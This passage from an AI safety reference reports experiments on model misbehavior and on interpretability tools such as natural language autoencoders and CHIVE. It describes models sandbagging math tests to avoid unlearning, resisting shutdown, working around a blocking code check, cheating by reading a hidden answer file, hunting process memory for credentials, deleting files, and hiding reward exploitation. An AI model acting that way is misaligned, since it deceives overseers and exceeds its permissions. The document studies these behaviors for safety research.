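The most detailed of these investigations concerns Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model's task was to make a startup's fundraising email to investors as compelling as possible. The startup's files included a legal review, which revealed that 73% of its revenue came from a security agency in Myanmar that used the product to track the Rohingya, a persecuted minority. In 65% of runs Kimi K2.5 blew the whistle, usually by disclosing the problem in the email. In other runs it refused the task, or improved the email without disclosing the problem. DeepSeek v3.2 never blew the whistle in the same situation.

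The chains of thought suggested several motives. Kimi K2.5 wrote about human rights, securities law and the investors' interests, and it often noted that it was working in an automated process whose logs people rarely checked. Aditya and Gerson edited the situation to test each motive.

| Change to the situation | Whistleblowing rate |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| The legal review contains nothing worrying | 0% |
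| The product tracks vehicles, not people | 35% |
| The prompt no longer mentions the automated process | 51% |
| The review says investors face no risk | 54% |
| The review says the operations are lawful | 56% |
| Disclosure would probably put the company out of business | 57% |
| Disclosure would cause the company significant damage | 64% |
| Several factors removed together | about 3% |

The ethical content had by far the largest effect, though it accounts for less than half of the whistleblowing. The smaller effects are less certain. A follow-up experiment used the 70 runs in which the model had warned investors, which implies roughly 108 runs in the original condition. With that many runs in each condition, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 13 percentage points. The 30-point drop is well outside that range, but the drops of 9 and 11 points are within it. However,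 the fall to 3% shows that the lesser factors mattered in combination.

Next, Aditya and Gerson kept the surveillance and changed who would receive the email. Kimi K2.5 disclosed the problem in 88% of emails to the company's board, 65% to new investors and 56% to a company considering buying it. The rate was 29% for a reporter, 23% for a regulator, 16% for an internal newsletter and 11% for landlords. If the model had disclosed the problem simply because it objected to the surveillance, or to hold the company accountable, the rates for the reporter and the regulator should have been higher. The researchers conclude that it was protecting recipients who could lose money by acting on incomplete information.

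This conclusion is slightly at odds with the finding that ethics mattered most. Both can hold if the abuses made the information worth disclosing and the recipient's stake determined whether to disclose it in the email. Another possibility is that some of the 30 points reflect investor protection, because the ethical edit also made the product a safer investment. The legal review warned that the surveillance could break investors' own ethical rules and harm their reputations, and the edited product tracks only vehicles.

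### What Kimi K2.5 gave as its reasons

In another version, the model had to justify each change to the email in a note for auditors. When it blew the whistle, it cited protecting investors 100% of the time, legal compliance 97% and ethical concerns 84%. Removing the most cited motive did not make the most difference. An overseer who ranked the motives by how often the model cited them would have put ethics last.

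The notes were still of some use. The share that mentioned ethical motives fell from 84% to 26% after the switch from people to vehicles, which is evidence that the edit changed what it was supposed to change. The more demanding task of ranking its five most important motives also helped. Human rights came first most often and legal compliance second, which agrees with the edits at least about the top motive. When asked why it had warned investors in particular, the model answered all 70 times that it was to protect them, not to use them to hold the company accountable. That matches the results for different recipients but adds little to them, because the model chose from a short list after the fact.

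### Reasons that hide behind other reasons

Changing the company's country from Myanmar to Sweden seemed to make almost no difference. The rate fell from 65% to 59%, which could easily be chance. Aditya and Gerson tried the same change after removing several other factors, both with and without a cue that the company was misrepresenting its business.

| Several other factors already removed | Myanmar | Sweden |
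|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation cue present | 18% | 13% |
| Misrepresentation cue removed | 19% | 3% |

The baseline rate of the behavior is 18%. Removing the cue doesn't change the rate and changing the country changes it little, but doing both nearly eliminates the behavior. As with Alice's trip to the office, when one reason is removed, the other is still enough to produce the behavior.

Some of this masking is simple arithmetic. Suppose that the country prompts a warning in a fixed share b of the runs in which nothing else has. The bottom row of the table gives

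b = (0.19 − 0.03) / (1 − 0.03) ≈ 0.165.

In the original situation, the Swedish version produced warnings in 59% of runs, so only the other 41% were left for the country to affect. The predicted rate for Myanmar is

0.59 + 0.165 × 0.41 ≈ 0.66,

almost exactly the 65% the researchers observed. A real effect of 16 points can thus shrink to 6 or 7 when stronger reasons are present. The same calculation fails for the top row, where it predicts 27% and the true figure is 18%. There the cue and the country seem to have stood in for each other. An overseer who tests factors only one at a time could clear a motive that would take over as soon as someone removed the main one.

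### Apparent laziness in Kimi K2 Thinking

*Model Incrimination* also investigated a related model, Kimi K2 Thinking, that appeared to avoid work. The model had to add an automatic check for a common kind of programming error to a software library and then save its changes. The library already contained many of these errors, so the check blocked the save. The model could fix all the errors or break its instructions by working around the check. It used a workaround in 13% of runs. In its chains of thought, the model remarked that fixing everything would be a lot of work, and sometimes argued that its own approach was more proper than the user's.

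The researchers first asked whether the model was avoiding effort or had misunderstood the job. If it was avoiding effort, workarounds should become steadily rarer as the number of errors falls, and they did. If it had misunderstood, it should sometimes recommend leaving the errors alone when someone describes the situation and asks what to do, but it never did. These results are good evidence that the model was lazy, in the sense that it tended to prefer whatever took less effort. This conclusion doesn't depend on the model's remarks about work, which only suggested what to test.

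The researchers found it harder to establish whether the model knew that the user would object. They reasoned that a model that knew this would try to hide what it had done, so they let the model choose how broadly its work would be reviewed. A narrow review would miss the workaround, and a broad one would find it. Kimi K2 Thinking did not choose the narrow review more often after taking a workaround than after fixing the errors properly.

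The lack of a cover-up is weak evidence that the model was not misaligned. The model may have suspected a test, found the choice confusing or been unwilling to go that far. The experiment also measures concealment, while misalignment is defined by whether the model knew it was acting against the user's wishes, and people often cut corners knowingly without bothering to hide it. The advice the model gave when asked about the situation as an outsider suggests that it could tell what the user wanted, but it may have lost sight of this while working or talked itself out of it. The researchers report real laziness and no substantial evidence of misalignment, though they say they could easily be wrong about the misalignment.

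### When clearer instructions stop the behavior

In the shutdown case at the start of this reference, Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped resisting once the prompt gave priority to allowing shutdown. This counts in favor of the hypothesis that the model was confused about its priorities, which predicted the result, and a strong drive for self-preservation should have survived a change of wording. A weak drive might not have, because a model that cared somewhat about staying on but more about obeying explicit orders would also have given in once the order was plain enough. Whether the model was confused or had a weak drive hardly matters for choosing a remedy in that setting, but it would matter a great deal in a setting where nobody had thought to give the order.

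A better edit removes the confusion without adding an order. Aditya and Gerson tried this with DeepSeek R1, which deliberately underperformed on a mathematics test when a document said that a model scoring above 50% would lose its mathematical knowledge and not be deployed. In one edit, they moved the warning into a log of deleted text, with a comment that the policy still applied but that models weren't supposed to see it. R1 could still read the threat, so if it was failing to avoid the consequences, it had as much reason as before to fail. But it could no longer take the passage as a hint that the user wanted it to fail. This edit and other clarifications together reduced underperformance from 60.5% to 4.2%.

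The same edits reduced underperformance in OpenAI's o3 from 31.6% to zero, and Aditya and Gerson initially concluded that confusion fully explained both models' behavior. A researcher who worked on *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, which had studied o3 in a similar test, disagreed. In that study, o3 underperformed when a high score would lead to unlearning or prevent deployment, but not when it would have some unrelated consequence. This happened with many prompts that never mentioned deployment, so a conflict between the prompt and the document couldn't explain it. The researcher added that some set of edits will almost always make bad behavior disappear, so an investigator could use this method to excuse nearly anything.

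The other side replied that they had designed the edits for R1 and applied them to o3 without any searching, and conceded that their conclusion about o3 was too strong. The explanation of R1's behavior is better supported, because R1's readable chain of thought often showed the confusion. For o3, the data on consequences are a reason to think that avoiding them was part of the motive. If an edit stops a behavior, the factor it changed was probably necessary for the behavior in that setting, but another motive may have been necessary too.

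### Edits that miss their target

Even a sensible edit can fail to change what the investigator wanted to change. Aditya and Gerson tried a simple edit, telling R1 that the test was meant to measure its maximum mathematical ability, but R1 still underperformed in 50 of 143 runs (35%). Its reasoning often mentioned the added sentence and then gave the document priority. From the rates alone, a researcher might have concluded that confusion explained about half of the behavior and something worse explained the rest.

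An edit can also change more than the factor it was meant to test. In another experiment, Kimi K2 Thinking had 15 guesses to find a secret number from 1 to 1,024, but the feedback was right only 70% of the time. The model could cheat by opening the file that contained the number, and it did so in 76.8% of runs. To see whether the pressure of a serious evaluation was responsible, the researchers presented the task as a casual guessing game. Cheating fell to 56.5%. But the model also treated the task more often as a puzzle with a hidden trick, which encourages looking for files, so the true effect of the pressure was probably larger than the 20-point drop.

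To check for side effects, the researchers try several different edits aimed at the same factor and read the transcripts to see how the model interpreted each one. If edits with different side effects all change the behavior in the same way, the side effects are unlikely to be the cause. This method is slow and depends on reasoning that people can read. It also requires investigators to judge which edits count as failures, and they could bias those judgments toward a hypothesis they favor.

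Interactions between factors make the work slower still. Testing every combination of k factors takes 2ᵏ conditions, which is 64 for six factors and 4,096 for twelve. UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* describes a study that randomly switched twelve factors on and off in more than 600,000 runs, across 23 models and eleven test environments. Testing every combination once per model in each environment would have taken over a million runs. Random switching estimates each factor's average effect across many combinations of the others, so it may still detect a factor that matters only when others are absent. Anthropic has automated much of the work of proposing and testing edits.

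UK AISI sorted its factors into strategic ones, such as a conflict between the model's goals and its operators', and non-strategic ones, such as clarified instructions. Each group explained about half of the changes in unsanctioned behavior, though a different choice of factors could have given a different split. A goal conflict multiplied the odds of this behavior by roughly 1.5, which would raise a rate of 10% to about 14%. The institute takes this as some evidence of genuine misalignment in these situations, but says it doesn't know why the conflict has that effect. The models might be pursuing their own goals, or the conflict might merely draw their attention to the opportunity. Both explanations predict the same increase, so even 600,000 runs can't show which is right.

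### When the model suspects a test

All these experiments put models in invented situations, and a model that recognizes one may behave differently than it would in real use. Kimi K2.5 sometimes wrote that the fundraising email might be a test. Aditya and Gerson excluded those runs, less than 10% of the total, from their main results, but found almost the same whistleblowing rates in them as in the others. They infer that the model noticed the artificial setting but didn't adjust its behavior to suit the examiners.

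The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model may recognize a test without saying so. If Kimi K2.5 nearly always suspected a test but only occasionally mentioned it, it would be suspicious in both groups of runs, and their rates would match even if suspicion affected its behavior. Realistic settings reduce this problem. Comparing one edited version with another also helps, because suspicion that is equally strong in both can't by itself explain a difference between them, though it could still explain why the model behaved well in both.

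### Whether there is a stable motive to find

A more basic objection is that the model may have no settled motive to discover. In the secret-number task, the way Kimi K2 Thinking began its reasoning strongly affected whether it cheated. Runs that opened with thoughts about the rules and the grading usually ended in cheating, while runs that went straight to the mathematics mostly didn't. Kimi K2.5 cheated in only 6 of 99 runs, but when the researchers had it continue from the first paragraph of one of those six, it cheated in 25 of 29.

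Kimi K2 Thinking's judgments of the act were also inconsistent. When asked after cheating whether reading the file was a legitimate solution, it answered yes about 80% of the time, but it never answered yes when the same behavior was described in the third person. R1's loyalty to its earlier copy also weakened considerably when the researchers deleted the one sentence in the note that expressed the copy's hope that R1 would understand.

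An inferred reason avoids part of this objection because it only has to predict what the model does. Kimi K2 Thinking cheated much less as the feedback became more reliable, and in only 8.1% of runs when the feedback was always right. "It cheats when the honest method is likely to fail" is therefore a useful inferred reason, however the model came to have that tendency. It predicts how often the model will cheat, but it doesn't explain why one run ended in cheating and an identical one didn't, which an overseer investigating a single incident may want to know.

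An inferred reason is also only as good as its predictions. Aditya and Gerson suggest measuring how well they understand a behavior by using results from some conditions to predict the rates in untested ones. By that standard, they would have little confidence in their understanding of DeepSeek v3.2's behavior. In the tampered-test experiment, whether the model concealed more for an earlier copy or for a human whistleblower depended on the reason for the tampering, and they saw no simple rule for predicting the result of a new combination.

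## What circuit-level findings can and cannot show

Recorded activations come from the run an overseer is asking about, so they may provide evidence that behavioral experiments can't. How much they can explain depends on what researchers have done with them.

### Four strengths of evidence

An active feature is the weakest mechanistic evidence. If the invoice-checking model approved a forged invoice while a feature labeled "forgery" was active, it may have ruled forgery out or merely read the word. Anthropic ran into this problem while training Claude Mythos Preview. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), the company flagged training transcripts in which features for deception, unsafe behavior and similar concepts were unusually strong. It then had to discard whole groups of transcripts in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. A probe's result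 is no stronger as evidence, even if the probe is highly accurate.

Attribution is stronger evidence because it estimates influence. A graph might indicate that the forgery feature pushed the model towards rejecting the invoice, while a feature for the supplier's familiar name pushed harder towards approval. But researchers calculate these influences on a substitute for the network, so *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) calls the result an approximation of the model's computation. Tracing also takes a lot of computation. To cover a long chain of thought, Shen and colleagues trace only a few selected tokens in each sentence, so their graphs can miss what happens at the other tokens.

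An intervention tests the original network. If researchers suppress the supplier feature and the model then rejects the invoice, something they changed affected the decision. They still need to check that a random change of the same size wouldn't have had the same effect. Even then, they may not know how the feature affected the decision, or whether it would matter for other invoices.

The best evidence for an account is that it correctly predicts cases nobody used in building it. If a familiar supplier name outweighs signs of forgery, the model should reject the same forged invoice from an unknown supplier and approve other forged invoices from familiar suppliers. An account that passes such tests is useful even if some of its labels are slightly wrong. It could still fail on a new kind of invoice, and a different account might make all the same predictions.

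### Why a label does not give a causal role

The texts that researchers use to label a feature show when it is active, but not how it affects the output. Two steering experiments on early versions of Mythos Preview show how much that effect can differ from what the texts suggest.

In one coding session, the model lacked the credentials it needed to sign a change, so it searched for them in the memory of a running program. A feature labeled "unsafe and risky code" was active on and off during the search. If the label described a motive, we would expect such searches to become less common when researchers weakened the feature and more common when they strengthened it.

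Weakening the feature reduced the search. The model did the task by ordinary means and never considered the program's memory. Strengthening the feature also reduced the search, because the model often stopped, called the task unsafe and refused to continue. In some other settings, Anthropic found that moderate strengthening made the model more likely to take a bad action, but at higher strengths it mostly refused.

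Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the risky action and a negative judgment of it. On this account, strengthening the feature a little makes the action more salient, and strengthening it a lot triggers a refusal. As evidence, Anthropic notes that the ten emotion directions most similar to the feature were all negative and intense, with "hateful" and "disgusted" near the top. The similarity was only about 0.13, where 1 means identical. Unrelated directions in such a large space usually score closer to 0, so this is some evidence of a negative association, but most of what the feature represents must be something else.

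The other experiment concerned destructive actions, such as deleting files that the user hadn't asked the model to delete. Researchers at Anthropic cut off real coding transcripts just before the action and had the model continue while they added emotion vectors to its activations. Emotion vectors are directions obtained from stories about characters who feel a given emotion. Adding "peaceful" or "relaxed" made destructive actions more common. Adding frustration, paranoia, or directions for traits such as "perfectionist" and "cautious" made them less common.

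Steering the model toward calm made destructive actions more likely, which few people would guess from the vectors' labels. Anthropic suspects that positive emotion vectors push the model to act at once, while negative ones make it stop and think, which usually leads it to notice the risks. Consistent with this, steering with positive vectors reduced how often the model deliberated before acting, and steering with negative vectors increased it. Even without steering, positive vectors were more active just before destructive actions than at similar points where the model paused to think. But steering changed both the deliberation and the action, so calm might also affect the action directly. To rule this out, researchers would have to add the "peaceful" vector while keeping the amount of deliberation the same.

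An overseer who knows only that the "unsafe and risky code" feature was active during a bad action can't tell whether the feature encouraged the action or discouraged it too weakly to prevent it. Steering the feature in both directions and at several strengths can help answer that question. But Anthropic found that the causal effects of individual features often changed during the later stages of training, so a result from one version of a model may be wrong for the next.

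### How a natural language autoencoder works

A label is only a few words long, and researchers can use only the features they have found. An activation verbalizer can in principle describe anything in an activation, but it is hard to train because nobody has a set of correct descriptions for it to learn from. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) presents a method that doesn't need those descriptions.

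The researchers record an activation, h, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The verbalizer starts out as a copy of that model. It receives a prompt in which h takes the place of one token, and it writes a description of a few short paragraphs. A second model, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the activation from it. Write ĥ for its attempt. The reconstruction loss is the average squared distance between the two,

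L = E‖h − ĥ‖²,

where E means the average over many activations. Training reduces this loss by adjusting both models. The reconstructor learns to produce better guesses, and reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to good guesses.

To make the loss easier to interpret, the team reports the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the descriptions and always guessed h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. For example, if guessing the average gave a squared error of 0.50 and the reconstructions gave 0.15, the score would be 0.7. The team's autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8. The descriptions therefore fail to convey 20% to 40% of the variation, and what an overseer is looking for could be in that part.

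Training from scratch failed because the verbalizer had never been given an activation in place of a word, so it produced nonsense. The team therefore first had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and summarize what a language model reading them would be "thinking about". They trained both models on these summaries, which raised the score to between 0.3 and 0.4 before the main training began. As a result, the verbalizer learned how to describe activations from another model's guesses about what happens inside models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this must have introduced biases, which they did not study carefully.

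### Good reconstructions with invented details

Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions from which the reconstructor can recover the activation, whether or not they are true. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. If the verbalizer always described a certain kind of legal text as an angry letter, the reconstructor could learn the pairing and recover the activation perfectly from the false description.

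The developers tested whether the two models had invented a private code. They shuffled the points in the descriptions, paraphrased them and translated them into French, and the scores fell only slightly. This is good evidence that the ordinary meaning of the words carries most of the information. But it doesn't answer Šekrst and Geld's objection, because a false statement remains false when paraphrased or translated, and the reconstructor could still use it.

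The verbalizer often makes false statements. When given a text about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. It also quoted a line that wasn't in a prompt about a poem. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, although the reconstructions improved.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for ways to spot these confabulations. Claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that the verbalizer repeated at several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true. The researchers also tested how much worse the reconstruction became when they deleted one claim from a description. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average, but the results were too noisy to establish whether any single claim was true. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) likewise evaluates faithfulness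 claim by claim, since one description can contain both true and false statements.

These checks have a serious gap because the researchers have no record of what the model believed, which is what an overseer usually wants to know. The researchers could score a claim about the text as true or false by reading the text, but the same rules of thumb may not work for claims about beliefs.

The team tested one belief, evaluation awareness, indirectly. They couldn't observe whether Claude Opus 4.6 thought it was being tested, but they could change how likely it was to think so. The verbalizer mentioned testing in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned it. The verbalizer also mentioned testing in 2 of 50 real coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations. When the team rewrote test prompts to look more like real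 requests, the verbalizer mentioned testing less often or equally often on all eleven evaluations they tried, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

This is fairly good evidence that the descriptions track something related to the belief, but they don't measure how strongly the model holds it. In one evaluation, the verbalizer detected less awareness than the model had openly expressed, probably because the team sampled only 50 tokens from each long transcript. When Anthropic compared a verbalizer with a probe for evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview, the two were only weakly correlated. The company considered the probe somewhat noisy, but an overseer with only one of these tools could not have noticed the disagreement.

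Descriptions can also guide interventions. Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the verbalizer's description of the line break suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, along with the related words. They used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, then added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

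In a second experiment, the model was told to give an odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and it usually gave an even one. The researchers edited the description so that even numbers brought a penalty instead of a reward, and the model chose odd numbers more often. This result is more informative than the rhyme experiment because the edit replaced only the words about reward, so it couldn't have worked just by making the model more likely to output a word in the edit. But the original behavior depended on small details of the prompt, and the team couldn't reproduce it through the model's public interface.

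The team usually takes a hypothesis from the descriptions and tests it by other means. In one case, a rigged tool returned 492 as the answer to a sum, but Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer, 491. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. In an attribution graph, a feature for numbers ending in 91 outweighed one for numbers ending in 92, which supported this hypothesis.

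### Several circuits for one behavior

Different accounts of a model's decision can pass the same intervention test equally well. Suppose the invoice model has two internal detectors and approves an invoice if either finds a match. One checks whether the same digits appear on the invoice and the purchase order, and the other checks whether the two amounts have the same value. The detectors always agree on ordinary invoices, so a researcher who disabled the value detector would find that the digit detector reproduced every decision, and could conclude that the model compares digits. A second researcher could disable the digit detector and conclude that the model compares values.

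Unusual invoices would show that both researchers were wrong. If the invoice gives the amount in words, the digit account predicts that the model will reject it, but the model approves it. If the order is for 4,800 yen and the invoice is for 4,800 dollars, the value account predicts that the model will reject the invoice, but the model approves that one too.

Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked how common this problem is. They used small networks trained on toy tasks, for which they could list every candidate explanation. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), they found several circuits that reproduced the behavior without error, several interpretations of a single circuit, and several algorithms that fitted the same network. The number of valid explanations rose sharply with the size of the network. The 2026 paper also reports its own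 experiments on Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, which suggest that the problem extends beyond toy networks.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that real models have many alternative circuits for low-confidence answers and fewer for high-confidence ones. Circuit findings may therefore be least reliable for borderline decisions.

The choice of method also affects which circuit researchers find. To test whether a neuron matters, they can set its activation to zero or replace it with the activation from another input. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* found that these two tests gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), circuits can also change markedly when researchers paraphrase the prompts that define a behavior. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits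 made of large components were consistent across examples of a task but overlapped heavily between tasks, while circuits made of single neurons were specific to their task but varied between examples.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that a careful analyst could reasonably make, and the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. Earlier work it cites had found different circuits that carried out the same computation, in which case it hardly matters which one a researcher reports. Most of this research concerns neurons and larger components. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* treats as an open question whether circuits made of features, like those in attribution graphs, have the same problem.

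An overseer can rely more on conclusions that all the rival circuits support. For the invoice model, both researchers could truthfully report that it approves ordinary invoices when the amounts match, but neither could make the more mechanistic claim that this depends on matching digits alone or values alone.

### Interventions that change the mechanism

Another problem with interventions is that a network may respond to the change by working differently. *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) found this in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, when it added three-digit numbers. The model writes out its steps, such as 511 + 30 = 541. The team changed 511 to 611 and checked whether the model would now write 641. Across five kinds of step, the output followed the change only 39.3% of the time on average. Even at the end, where the model only had to copy the sum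 it had just written, it gave the original answer about half the time.

This result suggests that the model often doesn't use its written steps, but it may have used them until someone tampered with them. To find out, the researchers focused on the second addition and controlled the model's attention, which determines how much information it takes from each earlier token.

| Attention during the altered run | Output follows the altered step |
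|---|---|
| Free to adjust | 21.1% |
| Fixed to patterns from ordinary runs | 73.3% |
| Fixed to patterns from other altered runs | 14.7% |

When the model couldn't shift its attention away from the altered number, it usually relied on that number. Fixing attention might itself have produced this effect, but the last row counts against this, because the effect disappeared there even though the researchers also fixed attention. A separate experiment supports the same conclusion. Changing the number's representation in the middle layers affected the output more than changing it in the earliest layers, possibly because it was then too late for the model to adjust. Most of the other steps showed a weaker pattern or none, and the task was very simple.

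Kang and colleagues relate their result to two known kinds of error. A part of the network that normally matters can look unimportant because other parts take over when researchers disable it. A part that normally does nothing can look important because changing it activates a dormant pathway. The result is also a warning about faithfulness tests that edit a chain of thought and count how often the answer changes, because a low count may mean either that the answer does not depend on the written reasoning or that the model detected the edit.

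### Testing interpretability tools against the transcript

An overseer needs to know whether mechanistic tools improve predictions about a model's behavior. In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested this with a system called CHIVE. CHIVE gives a model thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collects 30 responses to each. A stronger model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, picks out unexpected behaviors. It then investigates each one by editing the prompt, collecting new responses and measuring how the rate of the behavior changes. Finally, a judge scores how well these experiments support the proposed explanation.

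In one of the behaviors, Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, explained a piece of code incorrectly. The code's function, randomNum(max, min), multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min. With the values 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma's explanation gave the range as 2 to 9. Gemma made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses, and in only 1 of 30 after CHIVE renamed max and min to a and b.

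| Version of the prompt | Approximate error rate |
|---|---|
| Original names, max and min | 87% |
| Both renamed, to a and b | 3% |
| Only max renamed | 17% |
| Only min renamed | 7% |
| Both renamed, to upper and lower | 57% |
| Function shown without the surrounding code | 93% |
| Comment added to explain what max and min do | 73% |
| Gemma asked to look for bugs | 43% |

The names seem to have misled Gemma because together they suggest the limits of a range. Either name alone caused few errors, and a different pair with a similar meaning caused many. Gemma often traced the arithmetic correctly step by step and then gave a summary that contradicted it.

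Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into a prediction test. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a claim that a certain edit would change how often the behavior occurred by at least 30 percentage points, then asked it to estimate the probability that the claim was true. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the rate by 50 points or more and false if it had changed the rate by 15 or less, and they excluded the cases in between.

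In some versions of the test, the predictor could also use a tool that read Gemma's activations. The three tools were a natural language autoencoder, an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations), and a sparse autoencoder (which breaks an activation down into labeled features). The team repeated the test with two other predictors. The scores are AUCs, so guessing would give 0.5.

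| What the predictor had | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two tools made Gemini clearly worse at predicting. The result was the same for a second target model, for a reasoning model, and with more or fewer uses of the tools. Including the claims that the team had filtered out for having vague or unstable causes also made no difference.

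### Why the tools did not help

The predictors did use the tools' output. Sometimes this helped, as with randomNum, where the autoencoder described Gemma as generating an integer "between min and max". At other times it misled them. In one task, a user asked about streamers' goals without naming a channel, and Gemma filled in "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. Xqc is also a famous streamer, and the autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly mentioned famous streamers. The predictor concluded that changing the default would make no difference, but the change eliminated the behavior.

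The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but almost never included a statement that one caused the other. Karvonen and colleagues examined 479 true claims and found an explicit causal statement in the descriptions for only three (0.6%). Checking every token, instead of only those the predictor had chosen, raised this to just 1.2%. Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of true claims, but also for 30% of false ones. Most of what these clues contained was already visible in the transcript, and adding them to the predictor's own estimate improved its AUC by only 0.001.

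When no connection was stated, the predictor tended to answer that there was none. The autoencoder mostly made it more likely to label claims false, so its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones.

### How far the result reaches

The tools in this study could only read activations. The researchers excluded steering because changing the network comes close to running the experiment that the predictor was supposed to predict. They also didn't test attribution graphs. The study is therefore strong evidence about the weakest kind of mechanistic finding, that something is active, but little evidence about interventions. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that activations may not contain the causal relationship, in which case finding it would require access to weights or circuits. The activations may also contain it, but current tools fail to detect it.

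The behaviors were also fairly simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories. In their summary, Karvonen and colleagues accept that more sophisticated behaviors, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have clearer internal representations. But they don't find it encouraging that the tools failed where the causes were simple and easy to check.

The value of knowing what a model believed can also depend on a prediction about a changed situation. For example, a finding that a model considered its workaround legitimate is reassuring only if the model would not have used the workaround had it considered it illegitimate. This weakens another reply, that people mostly use these tools to find out what a model believed rather than to predict the effect of an edit. The researchers conclude that causal claims based on such tools should count only as "suggestive evidence" for now. They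 add that most case studies in system cards don't compare the tool with a reader who has only the transcript, so nobody can tell how much the tool contributed.

The best evidence for the tools comes from audits of models that researchers have deliberately altered. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained to exploit supposed flaws in the systems that score models during training, and to hide this. It had learned about the flaws from documents describing a fictional Oxford study. An auditing agent with the autoencoder could find this root cause without seeing the training data, which earlier tools had not done reliably. Autoencoders trained on a later layer revealed only individual flaws, not the idea connecting them. However, the verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained some of the knowledge it was meant to uncover.

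Other audits used models trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), verbalizers trained on the original models produced the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions in twelve altered models. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) described the difference between the altered and original models' activations and recovered the word for most of the models. A word that never appears in the text can't have been copied from it, which partly answers the common objection that verbalizers may only be rewriting the text the model is reading. However, a verbalizer might still infer "snow" from hints about winter.

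These successes don't contradict the CHIVE result. Training a model to keep a secret puts concepts in its activations that the conversation doesn't explain, which an auditor can find. By contrast, two words in the prompt caused Gemma to misread randomNum. A tool that reported both words would have added nothing, because the predictor already had them and lacked information about how they affected Gemma. Overseers can therefore expect more from these tools when they suspect a hidden objective than when they want to know which of several visible considerations influenced the model's decision.

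The tools' defenders also value them as a source of hypotheses, even if other methods have to test those hypotheses. Karvonen and colleagues checked this against four behaviors that the autoencoder's developers had explained with its help. They described each behavior, but not its cause, to Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 and asked for likely causes. For every behavior, at least 60% of attempts included the right cause in the first three guesses. The test covered only four behaviors, and the people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, which could have made the causes easier to guess. Still, a tool saves little work if it suggests hypotheses that an experienced reader would have suggested without it.

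Some tools get more information from activations than a reader gets from the text. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognize unfaithful reasoning from how representations changed across layers and over the course of a chain of thought. Its balanced accuracy, for which guessing gives 0.5, averaged 0.749 on one model and 0.737 on another. The best rival methods reached 0.655 and 0.644, and a language model judging the text did worse still. Shen and colleagues also beat earlier detectors by measuring how far a model's circuits diverged from its written reasoning. These classifiers learned from labeled examples, which CHIVE's predictors didn't have. They can show an overseer that an explanation is probably unfaithful, but not which cause it left out.

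### Training a model to predict itself

CHIVE's experiments can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues showed Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B their own transcripts and trained them to answer yes or no when asked whether a given edit would have changed what they did. The larger model had investigated its own behavior, so it wasn't just learning from a more capable model.

Both models improved, including on hint tests not used in training. In one test, a user described a dispute, gave an opinion about who was in the wrong and asked for a verdict. Before training, Qwen3-8B always said that removing the opinion would change its verdict. After training, it said so in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% of those where it hadn't. The larger model always said before training that removing the opinion would not change its verdict, and after training it recognized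 only 11% of the cases where the opinion had mattered. On new CHIVE experiments, both models did about as well as Opus 4.8 did from reading the same transcripts.

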